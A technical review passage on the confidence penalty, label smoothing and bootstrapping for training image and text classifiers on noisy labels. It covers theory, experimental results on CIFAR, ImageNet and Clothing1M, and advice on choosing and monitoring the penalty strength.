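Lukasik and colleagues checked a ResNet-32's predictions on its own CIFAR-100 training images to see where the gains came from. The "other class" column below is the remainder after subtracting the two shares they report.

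| α | Correctly labelled: true class | Mislabelled: true class | Mislabelled: wrong label | Mislabelled: other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.75% | 39.92% | 17.88% | 42.20% |
| 0.1 | 87.99% | 48.58% | 12.27% | 39.15% |
| 0.2 | 88.27% | 53.01% | 8.32% | 38.67% |

Smoothing reduced memorisation of the wrong labels by 10 points, which was more than half. Accuracy on the true classes of the same images rose by 13 points, so smoothing also corrected some images that the network had placed in neither the true class nor the wrongly labelled one. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images did not suffer.

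Even without smoothing (first row), this network memorised fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels, whereas a ResNet-34 in Liu and colleagues' experiment eventually memorised almost all of them. A small network cannot give each training image its own prediction, and smoothing had its effect under that constraint. If the logits could move freely, the wrong label would be the most probable class at every α below one, as it is under the confidence penalty. This experiment did not include the entropy term, so the size of these gains is evidence only for smoothing.

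### Why an unbiased correction can lose

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, give one reason why backward correction can work less well than expected. They analyse a linear classifier trained with squared error and weight decay on two Gaussian clouds, when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. The correction gives the same average output as training on clean labels but increases the output's variance, though negligibly when there are few dimensions. In their illustration, with 5,000 examples and noise rates of 40% and 30% for the two classes, raising the number of dimensions from 50 to 1,000 spread the corrected outputs so widely that accuracy became poor. Choosing the correction's parameters to maximise accuracy worked better than setting them to the true noise rates.

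Bias is thus a poor guide when data are scarce relative to the size of the model, which makes smoothing's success less paradoxical but does not explain it. If both classes have the same noise rate, backward correction in this model only multiplies every target by the same constant, so it changes no predicted class.

### The shrinkage explanation

Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit of smoothing as a kind of weight shrinkage. Their simplest case is a linear model trained with squared error. If X holds the inputs and W* the best weights for one-hot labels, smoothing changes the solution to

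(1 − α)W* + (α/C)(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀJ

where J is a matrix of ones. If the inputs are centred on zero, the last term disappears and smoothing just shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − α.

This calculation cannot explain better accuracy. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the largest logit largest, and so does the last term, which adds the same amount to every class's logit. With squared error and a linear model, smoothing therefore changes no predictions.

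With cross-entropy, more of the explanation for label smoothing carries over to the confidence penalty. Lukasik and colleagues prove that zero weights minimise the smoothing term for a linear classifier. Zero weights also minimise the entropy term, because they give equal logits and therefore the highest possible entropy. However, the entropy term shrinks weights only weakly once they are very large.

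They illustrate the effect with two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with a variance of 0.01. The best boundary passes through the origin. They then relabel 5% of the negative examples as positive. Logistic regression, the two-class form of a linear softmax classifier, now places its boundary closer to the negatives. Increasing the smoothing α from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.5 gradually moves the boundary back, and so does a penalty on the squared weights.

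Shrinking each cloud to a single point shows why. All labels at the positive point agree, so cross-entropy raises the log-odds there without limit. At the negative point, the 5% of wrong labels hold the log-odds at log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The boundary lies where the log-odds are zero, so it converges to the negative point as the log-odds at the positive point grow. If the clouds have some width, the boundary stops earlier. Any penalty that keeps the log-odds at the positive point finite also stops the boundary before it reaches the negative point. The table gives the boundary's position as a fraction of the distance from the midpoint to the negative point. Each β matches the α in its row for a single example with two classes.

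| α | Boundary with smoothing | Matching β | Boundary with the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The confidence penalty repairs the boundary too, though less completely at the same permitted confidence.

The example depends on one class having noisier labels than the other. If 5% of the labels on each side were wrong, the log-odds would settle at 2.94 and −2.94, and the boundary would stay at the midpoint even without a penalty. The example therefore does not explain the improvements on CIFAR and ImageNet, where the noise was symmetric. Lukasik and colleagues describe the formal link between smoothing and shrinkage as an open question, and Shoham and colleagues add that it was unclear how shrinkage would lead to noise tolerance.

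### Extreme smoothing

*Rethinking Label Refurbishment* (Lu, Xu and He, 2023) reports that label smoothing worked best at high strengths, α = 0.8 or 0.9, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target gives the annotated class 0.19 and each other class 0.09, so training pushes the network towards nearly uniform predictions.

They propose that extreme smoothing keeps the weights close to their initial values, rather than close to zero as the shrinkage account suggests. To test this, they trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and tracked the weights. An ordinary weight penalty quickly reduced the weights' overall size. Smoothing with α = 0.9 hardly changed their size, and they moved about as far from their initial values as they did under a penalty on that distance. Raising α to 0.95 and 0.99 reduced the movement further.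 Accuracy held up better with either extreme smoothing or the distance penalty than with cross-entropy alone.

Their theory supports this account less well than their measurements do. It assumes squared error and treats a very wide network as a fixed kernel method, which is accurate when the weights barely move. Here, smoothing multiplies the trained network's output by 1 − α and adds the same function to every class, so the predicted classes do not change, as in the linear case. The trained network still fits every wrong label. Their upper bound on the error contains a factor of 1/(1 − α), so at α = 0.9 it is ten times looser than without smoothing. The theorem limits the harm smoothing can do when there are enough data, but it does not explain why smoothing would beat plain training.

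A simpler possibility is that extreme smoothing slows training down. When the network predicts all classes as equally likely, as it roughly does at the start, smoothing multiplies the gradient by exactly 1 − α. At α = 0.9 the initial gradient is about a tenth of its usual size, which could act like early stopping. A confidence penalty of β = 7 would stop a free prediction at the same 0.19 without shrinking the initial gradient in this way, because the slope of the entropy is zero at a uniform prediction.

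Lu and colleagues tested the accuracy of training with the confidence penalty only up to β = 0.9, where a free prediction can still reach a probability of about one half. They did not measure how far the weights moved under the penalty, so they have shown only for label smoothing that the weights stay close to their initial values. They also state that the confidence penalty gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels, which is incorrect because the penalty flattens predictions even with unlimited data.

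The least-squares argument applies to both techniques. When the logits are close together, KL(u‖p) and KL(p‖u) have the same quadratic approximation, so smoothing with strength α behaves like a confidence penalty with β = α/(1 − α). Shoham and colleagues treat the two together for this reason. Extreme smoothing also comes much closer to the conditions the argument requires than the usual confidence penalty. With ten classes, the labelled logit's lead is 75% of its least-squares value under smoothing at α = 0.9, compared with 42% under the confidence penalty at β = 1. This would fit with the success of extreme smoothing under symmetric noise, which least squares tolerates. However, smoothing, like the confidence penalty, still lacks a proof for deep networks.

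High values of α do not always work well. Lukasik and colleagues' ImageNet results already worsened at 0.6. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested label smoothing together with a filter for uncertain examples, using a sentence-difficulty classifier trained on noisy labels. An α of 0.1 worked best, and predictions got worse at 0.15 and above.

### Theories of memorisation and clustering

*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on the network's internal features, the values its last layer receives. To memorise a cat mislabelled as a dog, a network must move that cat's features towards those of dogs. Since similar inputs have similar features, this also spreads out the features of other cats, including new ones, which Nguyen and colleagues call dilation.

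They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. Dilation rose roughly in proportion to memorisation when memorisation was small or moderate, and at the same rate with cross-entropy as with label smoothing at α = 0.1. Smoothing led to less memorisation and, with very few exceptions, better test accuracy. Assuming this proportional relationship, they then prove that, with two classes and sufficiently little noise, the best solution with smoothing has less dilation relative to the distance between the classes than the best solution with cross-entropy.

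One weakness is the use of an absolute distance between features to measure memorisation. Label smoothing also draws the two classes closer together, so part of the measured reduction may be a change of scale. The confidence penalty might have a similar effect, since it also limits how far apart the logits need to be. But squared error and another form of softened labels followed different curves from cross-entropy, so the entropy term may have its own curve too. The proof also applies only to label smoothing.

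In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) treats smoothing as a form of compression that keeps what the input reveals about the target and discards the rest. Kudo shows that smoothing finds optimal solutions to this trade-off if the model is flexible enough and the same input never has conflicting labels. Random label noise violates the second condition in the population the data come from, so the result explains why smoothing makes models insensitive to irrelevant features better than it explains why they tolerate wrong labels.

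Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) give the most general recent theory in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. Without a penalty, training a linear classifier on separable data keeps enlarging the logits, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on the few examples nearest to it. A convex penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing, gives each example a finite target instead, and training finds the weights that cluster the logits most tightly around their targets. Beck et al. prove that, for Gaussian data or a quadratic loss, these weights give Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that divides the difference between the class means by the spread of the data in each direction.

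The direction of Fisher's discriminant depends on the data, not the penalty, so the penalty's form and strength should have little effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier to distinguish aeroplanes from cats using the frozen outputs of a ResNet-18. Accuracy jumped when they added a quadratic penalty, then levelled off as they strengthened it. In an idealised case where the inputs vary only in directions that carry no information about the class, any convex penalty halves the data needed for perfect test accuracy, from two examples per dimension to one.

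The Gaussian theorem does not cover the entropy term, because the term is not convex in the logits, but part of the argument still applies. The penalised loss has a single finite minimum for each example and is nearly quadratic close to it, so if the logits cluster there, they should lead to roughly the same classifier. In the idealised case, the proof relies only on that single minimum, so the best solution is the same with the entropy term, although gradient descent may have more trouble reaching it.

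This theory assumes correct labels and noisy inputs. For two balanced classes with opposite means and unlimited data, symmetric label noise moves the class means closer together and adds spread along the line between them, which leaves Fisher's direction unchanged. This is the same tolerance that least squares has, and it extends to smoothing and, approximately, to the entropy term. With a limited number of examples, wrong labels can still tilt the boundary.

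## Measured accuracy under label noise and the choice of strength

Theory does not establish how much the confidence penalty improves accuracy at practical strengths. Wang, Hua and colleagues ran the most direct test in *ProSelfLC*, training the same network on the same noisy labels separately with cross-entropy, the penalty and label smoothing. The penalty raised accuracy by six to seven percentage points on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. In a newer benchmark on CIFAR-10, it gained less than one point and slightly reduced accuracy at the highest noise rate.

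### The direct test on CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 for 30,000 updates of 256 images each, or about 154 passes through the data, using random crops and flips. They tried three strengths of each technique. To choose settings, they trained on 80% of the images and measured accuracy on the other 20%, which had trusted labels. They then retrained on the whole noisy training set. The figures below are test accuracies at the end of training, which can be much lower than the best accuracy reached earlier.

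| Noise (share of all labels wrong) | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% (20%) | 58.0% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| Symmetric, 40% (40%) | 50.1% | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| Symmetric, 60% (60%) | 37.9% | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| Asymmetric, 20% (8%) | 66.6% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Asymmetric, 30% (12%) | 63.4% | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| Asymmetric, 40% (16%) | 59.5% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

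Cross-entropy reached 69.0% accuracy on clean labels. With 20% symmetric noise, its accuracy fell by 11 points, and the penalty recovered 6 of them. The penalty also recovered about half of the lost accuracy at all three asymmetric rates, but only about a third at 40% symmetric noise and about a fifth at 60%. The similar recovery under light noise of both kinds suggests that the penalty's benefit does not depend on the least-squares argument, which covers only symmetric noise and would need a β in the thousands with 100 classes.

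With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. The gains over cross-entropy under symmetric noise are far larger. The differences between the penalty and label smoothing are mostly too small to rank the two, except at 60% noise, where smoothing led by 2.4 points. All runs used the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The penalty also did better than several losses designed for noisy labels. At 40% symmetric noise, the paper lists accuracies of 53.3% for generalised cross-entropy and 53.7% for symmetric cross-entropy. Those figures come from an earlier publication, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

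These results depend heavily on measuring accuracy at the end of training. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, trained a network with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 after redrawing half of the labels at random. Its accuracy was 46.7% at the best epoch but averaged 37.3% over the last ten epochs. Stopping at the right time can therefore raise accuracy as much as the penalty did, and the penalty will probably help less than the table suggests for someone who can do so.

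### Accuracy at different strengths

Wang and colleagues weighted the entropy by ε = 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5, which corresponds to β = ε/(1 − ε). For each ε, the next table gives β and the probability at which a single free example would stop when there are 100 classes.

| β | Stopping probability | Clean | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 69.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
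| 0.14 | 0.94 | 69.5% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 39.6% | 60.3% |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 69.3% | 61.0% | 53.3% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 68.7% | 64.0% | 56.8% | 44.1% | 64.4% |

On noisy labels, accuracy was highest at β = 1 in every case, including the two asymmetric rates not shown. Since β = 1 was the strongest setting tried, the best value may be higher. Under symmetric noise, raising β from 0.33 to 1 increased accuracy by about three points, with no sign of levelling off. On clean labels the order was reversed, with the weakest penalty giving the highest accuracy, although the differences are close to the sampling error.

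The penalty and label smoothing differ in strength at the same ε. At ε = 0.5, a free prediction can reach 0.505 under smoothing but only 0.28 under the penalty. Smoothing did best at ε = 0.5 under symmetric noise and at ε = 0.25 under asymmetric noise, and the latter value lies inside the range tried.

The ε form is the usual loss divided by 1 + β, which is 2 in this experiment. Anyone who copies β = 1 from here into the usual loss should therefore also halve the learning rate and double the weight decay.

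On ImageNet with its ordinary labels, the penalty reduced accuracy at every strength. A ResNet-50 reached 75.5% with cross-entropy alone and 75.2%, 74.8% and 74.6% with the penalty at β = 0.14, 0.33 and 1. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the smallest drop could be chance but the largest probably is not. The same β limits confidence more with 1,000 classes than with fewer. If each prediction could be chosen freely to minimise the loss, the label would get a probability of 0.83, 0.45 and 0.18 at these three strengths. Label smoothing also lowered accuracy at all three settings, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

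### Labels from shopping websites

Wang and colleagues tested the techniques on Clothing1M, whose label errors occurred naturally. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and chose settings on the dataset's separate clean validation images. Cross-entropy reached 71.8% accuracy, the confidence penalty 72.4% and label smoothing 72.6%.

Li and Zhu report a test set of 10,526 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The penalty's gain of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence of any benefit, even though an estimated 38.5% of the training labels are wrong. The CIFAR-100 results may not carry over, because labels on shopping sites probably confuse particular garments with each other and the network started from useful features.

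Differences in training recipes matter more than the penalty on this dataset. For plain cross-entropy, *Self-Filtering* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports 64.5%, and *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.9%. The penalty's gain is about a twelfth of the gap between 64.5% and the 71.8% above. A comparison with another paper's baseline therefore gives little evidence about the effect of an entropy term.

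### A newer test with smaller gains

Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025), in *PENEX*, used the confidence penalty as a baseline for a new loss. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with dropout but no augmentation. The table gives final test accuracy.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.5% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
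| 10% symmetric noise | 72.4% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 68.2% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 56.9% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| 10% asymmetric noise | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| Human errors (CIFAR-N) | 69.7% | 70.3% | 71.7% |

The entropy penalty improved on cross-entropy by at most 0.9 points, and at 40% noise it did slightly worse. Label smoothing and the new loss, an exponential loss with a different penalty on the logits, both beat the entropy penalty in every row. The new loss led it by 0.6 to 4.2 points on the noisy labels. The reported uncertainty of about 0.4 points per figure comes from resampling the test images and does not include variation between training runs.

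Several differences from the CIFAR-100 experiment could explain the smaller gains. The network was much smaller and had dropout, which already limits memorisation. Label smoothing also helped less here, adding 2.1 points at 40% noise compared with 7.1 on CIFAR-100, so part of the explanation must lie in the data or the network. Augmentation is a less likely reason. Pereyra and colleagues found that it removed the penalty's benefit on clean CIFAR-10 labels, but the CIFAR-100 experiment used augmentation and still showed large gains under noise.

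Kladny and colleagues may have put the penalty at a disadvantage by how they chose β. They searched from 0 to 10, with 50 trials per method, and kept the value with the lowest cross-entropy on validation images. Cross-entropy measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, so the β that minimises it may not give the highest accuracy. The validation images came from the training set, and if their labels included the planted errors, the search would also have favoured underconfident predictions.

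### Pretrained, language and large-scale models

Kladny and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to sort BBC news articles into five topics. With 200 training articles, its accuracy was 96.7% with cross-entropy, 97.0% with label smoothing and 97.4% with the penalty, the highest figure in the comparison. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.6 points, and the labels had no deliberately added errors. On ImageNet, a Vision Transformer's accuracy dropped from 64.8% to 64.1% with the penalty at β = 0.1. Kladny and colleagues took this strength from Pereyra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment without tuning it.

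Large datasets may leave little overfitting for the penalty to prevent. Lu, Sun and Gong (2019), in *Self-Teaching Networks*, trained speech recognisers on 30,000 hours of recordings and compared word error rates on three test sets. The penalty did not consistently improve the rates, which changed from 9.46% to 9.40%, from 19.56% to 19.44% and from 13.37% to 13.53%. However, they tried only strengths from 0.001 to 0.02. With their network's 9,404 output classes, even β = 0.02 would let a free prediction come within a few parts in 10¹⁸ of one. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny penalty does little, but not how a stronger one would perform.

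None of these experiments tests the confidence penalty when fine-tuning a pretrained image or language transformer on noisy labels. The pretrained network in the Clothing1M test was convolutional, and the RoBERTa test used ordinary labels. The closest work may be a 2024 benchmark of entropy regularisation by Marrium, Mahmood and Bennamoun, which *LiLAW* (2025) cites. The benchmark's title refers to fine-tuning Vision Transformers on noisy labels, but "entropy regularisation" can mean either raising or lowering entropy.

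There has also been little testing on human annotation errors. With such labels, the penalty improved the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points, and neither Wang's nor Kladny's group tested human labels for CIFAR-100. There is no basis yet for assuming that the six-point gains under symmetric noise extend to a modern pretrained classifier with human errors in its data.

### The penalty as part of a larger method

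The confidence penalty is also used in methods that try to find the wrong labels. In DivideMix, Li and colleagues train two networks and sort the examples by their loss. Examples with a small loss keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled data. The sorting relies on early learning, since a network that has not yet memorised a wrong label has a large loss on it.

Before the first sorting, both networks need a short warm-up on all the labels, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. With 40% asymmetric noise, training with ordinary cross-entropy overfitted within those 10 epochs. Most examples then had a loss near zero, so the method could not separate right labels from wrong ones. Adding the penalty at β = 1 spread the losses out and made them easier to separate. The penalty treats right and wrong labels alike, but it can preserve a difference in loss that the sorting step uses.

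The full method reached 93.4% at its best epoch and 92.1% at the end of training, compared with 85.0% and 72.3% for cross-entropy. Li and colleagues measured the effects of removing several components, but they did not test removing the entropy penalty, so its share of the gain is unknown. *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) kept this warm-up and changed the image augmentation. *SplitNet* (2022) also reports that warming up with cross-entropy alone works poorly under asymmetric noise, but it replaces the entropy term with a filter that discards suspicious labels.

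Wei and colleagues measured the effect of a different confidence penalty inside such a method. Their penalty raises the probability of another class only when it is less than a fifth of the label's probability, so it has no effect on moderate predictions. They used one version during warm-up and another during the main training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, where "paired" means that all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

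| Terms used | Paired noise | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Main training only | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Warm-up only | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Neither | 86.1% | 86.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the main training, after the method had removed many wrong labels. The result supports combining sample selection with some limit on confidence, but the entropy term might give a different gain.

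Sorting examples by loss works poorly in some newer settings. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) studied large pretrained networks with fixed parameters on medical images. The losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%, and selecting examples with small losses failed. A warm-up penalty chosen to help this selection may therefore be of little use there.

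Ordinary training techniques can improve accuracy more than the confidence penalty does, without identifying any wrong labels. Kang and colleagues combined cross-entropy with a sudden drop in the learning rate, strong and weak augmentation, and an average of the network's weights over training. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 70.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 52.5% for a published cross-entropy baseline. On Clothing1M, their recipe reached 73.8%. They did not include the confidence penalty, so we don't know whether adding it would help. All three techniques also counteract memorisation, so their gains probably overlap with the penalty's, and it makes sense to set them up first and then test whether the penalty improves the result.

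### Choosing a strength and a schedule

A coarse search over β = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 covers the useful range for most image classifiers, with β = 0 as the control. For data with many wrong labels, β = 1 is the natural starting point, because it was the best setting in all six noisy CIFAR-100 tests and is also the warm-up strength in DivideMix. The value 3 is an extrapolation, included because the best setting on CIFAR-100 was also the largest one tried. At β = 3, a free prediction would stop at a probability of 0.27 for the labelled class with ten classes and 0.13 with 100.

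When labels are mostly clean, β values of 0.1 and 0.3 are more sensible, and 0 may well work best. With many more classes, the search should include smaller values. One can also choose the highest confidence that fitted examples should reach and calculate the β that produces it.

A constant β is the best-tested choice. Wang's and Kladny's groups both held it fixed, so the case for a schedule rests mainly on how the gradients behave. Early in training, the penalty pushes against correct predictions on mislabelled examples, and raising β gradually avoids most of this effect. The increase should begin before the predictions saturate and the entropy term's gradient fades. A practical time to start is when accuracy on held-out images stops improving quickly but the network's confidence on the training set is still moderate.

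DivideMix uses the opposite schedule, with the penalty on during warm-up and off afterwards, because the penalty has to act before the method sorts the examples by loss. If the network will train on all the labels until the end, the penalty is most useful late.

A threshold is worth trying when the plain penalty helps with wrong labels but makes correct predictions too cautious. With 1,000 classes, a threshold of Γ = 1 and a strong penalty would let a free prediction reach a probability of about 0.90, whereas β = 1 without a threshold would stop it at 0.18. Wei and colleagues found that a value of 0.2 for their own threshold worked best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under symmetric noise, while the best amount of label smoothing was 0.1 on one and 0.4 on the other. Their threshold applies to a ratio of probabilities, so this value cannot be used as an entropy threshold.

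### What to record during training

The total loss is a poor guide because its minimum changes with β. For 100 classes and β = 1, the minimum loss per example is −2.63. Cross-entropy and entropy should therefore be plotted as separate curves, along with the share of training labels that the network predicts and its accuracy on held-out images. The training measurements should be made with dropout and augmentation switched off.

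The penalty is too weak to matter if mean training entropy ends close to its value in the β = 0 run. With 100 classes, the maximum entropy is 4.61, and fully fitted examples would settle at about 0.47 for β = 0.14, 2.5 for β = 0.33 and 3.9 for β = 1.

The fit to the labels reveals memorisation, which entropy cannot do. Suppose a share ρ of the training labels is wrong and the network predicts a share F of all the labels. Even if it predicts every correct label, it must have memorised at least

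(F − (1 − ρ))/ρ

of the wrong ones. At ρ = 0.4, a fit of 80% means that the network has memorised at least half of the wrong labels. A fit below 60% does not prove that it has memorised none, because it may be missing correct labels as well. To estimate ρ, one can check a random sample by hand. With 500 examples and a true rate of 40%, the estimate has a standard error of about two points.

These curves together separate the common failures:

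- If the penalty is too weak, entropy falls towards that of plain cross-entropy, the fit climbs past 1 − ρ, and held-out accuracy peaks and then drops.
- If it is too strong, entropy stays near log C, the fit remains well below 1 − ρ, and held-out accuracy rises slowly to a lower level than with a smaller β.
- If entropy is high but the fit still climbs past 1 − ρ, the network is memorising wrong labels with low confidence. A larger β may slow this down, but the wrong label can remain the most probable class at any β, so stopping earlier is the safer remedy.

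Underfitting caused by too low a learning rate can look much like underfitting caused by too strong a penalty. The β = 0 run, which has no penalty, helps to distinguish them because a low learning rate would affect it too.

### Tuning without clean labels

Wang and colleagues used 10,000 trusted labels to choose their settings, which few people with a noisy dataset have. Under symmetric noise, held-out images with noisy labels can take their place. Let A be the network's true accuracy on images it has not trained on. When a prediction is correct, it matches the noisy label with probability 1 − ρ. When it is wrong, it matches by coincidence with probability ρ/(C − 1). The measured accuracy is therefore

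M = A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ/(C − 1)

This rearranges to M = aA + ρ/(C − 1), where a = 1 − ρC/(C − 1) is the factor by which symmetric noise shrinks the average target. As long as a is positive, a higher true accuracy gives a higher measured accuracy. Apart from sampling error, the setting with the highest measured accuracy therefore also has the highest true accuracy, and it can be found without knowing ρ.

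Differences in accuracy are smaller when measured on noisy labels. With 100 classes and 40% noise, the final accuracies of 50.1% for cross-entropy and 56.8% for the penalty would be measured as 30.3% and 34.3%. The gap shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.0, so more images are needed to detect it. Near these accuracies, about 2.6 noisy labels give the same precision as one clean label, or about 3.9 at 60% noise. A held-out set of 10,000 noisy labels is still useful at both noise levels. Accuracy on such a set can also be used to decide when to stop training, provided that the held-out images are not used for training.

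The formula assumes that all wrong predictions are equally likely to match the noisy label, which is false under asymmetric noise. Suppose 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and the rest "cat". One network misclassifies 10% of cats as dogs, and another misclassifies 5% as horses. The second is more accurate, at 95% against 90%, but it matches only 57% of the noisy labels, while the first matches 58%. A perfect network would still score highest, at 60%, but accuracy measured on the noisy labels ranks these two in the wrong order.

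Unequal noise rates cause a milder version of the problem. A class with clean labels counts for more in the measured accuracy than a class with noisy ones, so a setting that gives up accuracy on the noisy class can look better than it is. With instance-dependent noise, a network may learn the annotators' mistakes, such as calling blurred cats dogs, and gain measured accuracy by repeating them. Web data can also contain near-duplicates. If copies of one photograph carry the same wrong label in the training and held-out sets, memorising that label raises measured accuracy.

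Held-out cross-entropy is not a safe substitute for accuracy, even under symmetric noise. With 40% noise, a ten-class network that always ranks the true class first has a cross-entropy on noisy labels of 1.55 if it gives that class a probability of 0.60, and 2.73 if it gives it 0.99. On clean labels, the values are 0.51 and 0.01. Both networks make the same predictions, but the less confident one has the lower cross-entropy on noisy labels, so using that measure to choose β would tend to give too large a value.

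When the noise is asymmetric or unknown, the best remedy is to relabel a random sample of the held-out images. With 1,000 relabelled images and an accuracy near 57%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. This is usually precise enough to detect a gain as large as the one on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, but not one as small as the 0.6-point gain on Clothing1M.

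## The opposite advice: rewarding confident predictions

Every penalty strength compared so far was zero or positive. Other methods reverse the sign of the entropy term, so the loss becomes −log p_y + γH(p) with a positive γ, and training rewards confident predictions. Researchers who use this method, called entropy minimisation, also report higher accuracy under label noise. The two findings are compatible because each sign helps a mislabelled example at one stage of training and harms it at another.

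The reward strengthens whichever class is ahead. For the earlier photograph of class 1 labelled as class 2, a penalty of β = 1 raised the downward slope on the true class's logit from 0.90 to 1.16 during early learning, whereas a reward of γ = 1 cuts it to 0.64. After memorisation, the penalty changed the slope for the wrong label's logit from −0.10 to +0.16, whereas the reward changes it to −0.36, which fixes the error more firmly.

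Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation in 2004 for datasets in which only some examples have labels. If the classes are well separated, a good classifier should be confident even about unlabelled examples. Extending the method to noisy labels means treating suspect labels almost as if they were missing.

### Bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, let a network partly overrule its labels. Their soft version replaces the one-hot label y with the mixture (1 − ε)y + εp, where p is the network's current prediction. The cross-entropy with this target is

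−Σ ((1 − ε)y_i + εp_i) log p_i = (1 − ε)(−log p_y) + εH(p)

Dividing the loss by 1 − ε gives −log p_y + γH(p), with γ = ε/(1 − ε). Soft bootstrapping is therefore the confidence penalty with a negative β. Reed and colleagues note the equivalence to entropy minimisation, but they omit a necessary minus sign when they print the loss.

They argue that a wrong label usually conflicts with what the network has learned from similar inputs. As the network improves, it can give such labels less weight, which improves it further. Their example is object detection, where annotators often miss objects. If a picture shows two people and only one is labelled, ordinary training penalises the network for detecting the other, so the network has to learn a distinction that does not exist. Mixing the network's prediction into the target reduces that penalty.

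The equivalence holds only if the gradient also passes through the prediction inside the target. If the program treats that prediction as a constant, the entropy term does not appear, and the slopes are p − (1 − ε)y − εp = (1 − ε)(p − y). These are the slopes of cross-entropy multiplied by 1 − ε, so soft bootstrapping only lowers the effective learning rate.

Even then, a moderate ε cannot protect a mislabelled example whose logits move freely. With two classes, let s be the probability of the wrong label. The slope of the loss for the label's logit, after division by 1 − ε, is

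−(1 − s)(1 − γs log((1 − s)/s))

The product s log((1 − s)/s) never exceeds 0.28, so if γ is below about 3.6 (ε = 0.78), the slope is always negative and the network eventually fits the wrong label. With ε = 0.9, a label whose probability starts below 0.44 settles at 0.03, and the network permanently keeps its own prediction, whether right or wrong.

Hard bootstrapping replaces p in the target with a one-hot vector for the network's most probable class. This version works even if the target is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. A free prediction that disagrees with its label moves towards a probability of ε for the class it favours and 1 − ε for the label. The favoured class stays ahead if ε is above one half, but if ε is below one half, the label overtakes it and then receives the whole target as the new most probable class.

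Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about the labels can produce a "delusional agent". According to Lu and colleagues, Reed's paper recommends a weight of 0.05 on the prediction, but Lu's own experiments with soft bootstrapping worked best at 0.6 to 0.7 and got worse above that. The decline begins near the weight at which the prediction for a two-class example can get stuck if it is free to change independently of other examples, though a network with shared parameters may not follow this calculation closely.

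### Trust that grows with time and confidence

A fixed ε gives the same weight to an untrained network's guesses as to a trained network's predictions. In *ProSelfLC*, Wang and colleagues instead calculate ε for each example at each step, as the product of two scores:

ε = g(t) · (1 − H(p)/log C), with g(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−B(t/Γ − ½)))

Here, t is the current step, Γ is the total number of steps, and B controls how suddenly trust rises. With B = 10, g(t) grows from 0.007 at the start to 0.5 halfway through and 0.993 at the end. The other factor is zero for a uniform prediction and one for a fully certain prediction. The network can therefore override a label only late in training and only when it is confident.

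Wang and colleagues give the example of a prediction of (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) for a photograph labelled as class 3. With ε = 0.8, a typical value for this prediction late in training, the target is (0.76, 0.008, 0.232). Its largest entry is now for class 1, so they say the method has corrected the label.

But training still moves this prediction towards the old, wrong label, because the predicted probability of 0.95 for class 1 is above the new target of 0.76. With the target held constant, the slopes for classes 1 and 3 are 0.19 and −0.19, about a fifth of their values under cross-entropy (0.95 and −0.96). That reduction may be enough if training ends soon or if correctly labelled photographs keep the prediction from changing.

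The gains below come from the same CIFAR-100 experiments that tested the penalty. They are measured at the end of training, in percentage points over plain cross-entropy.

| Noise | Soft bootstrapping, best fixed ε | ProSelfLC |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 5.2 | 6.8 |
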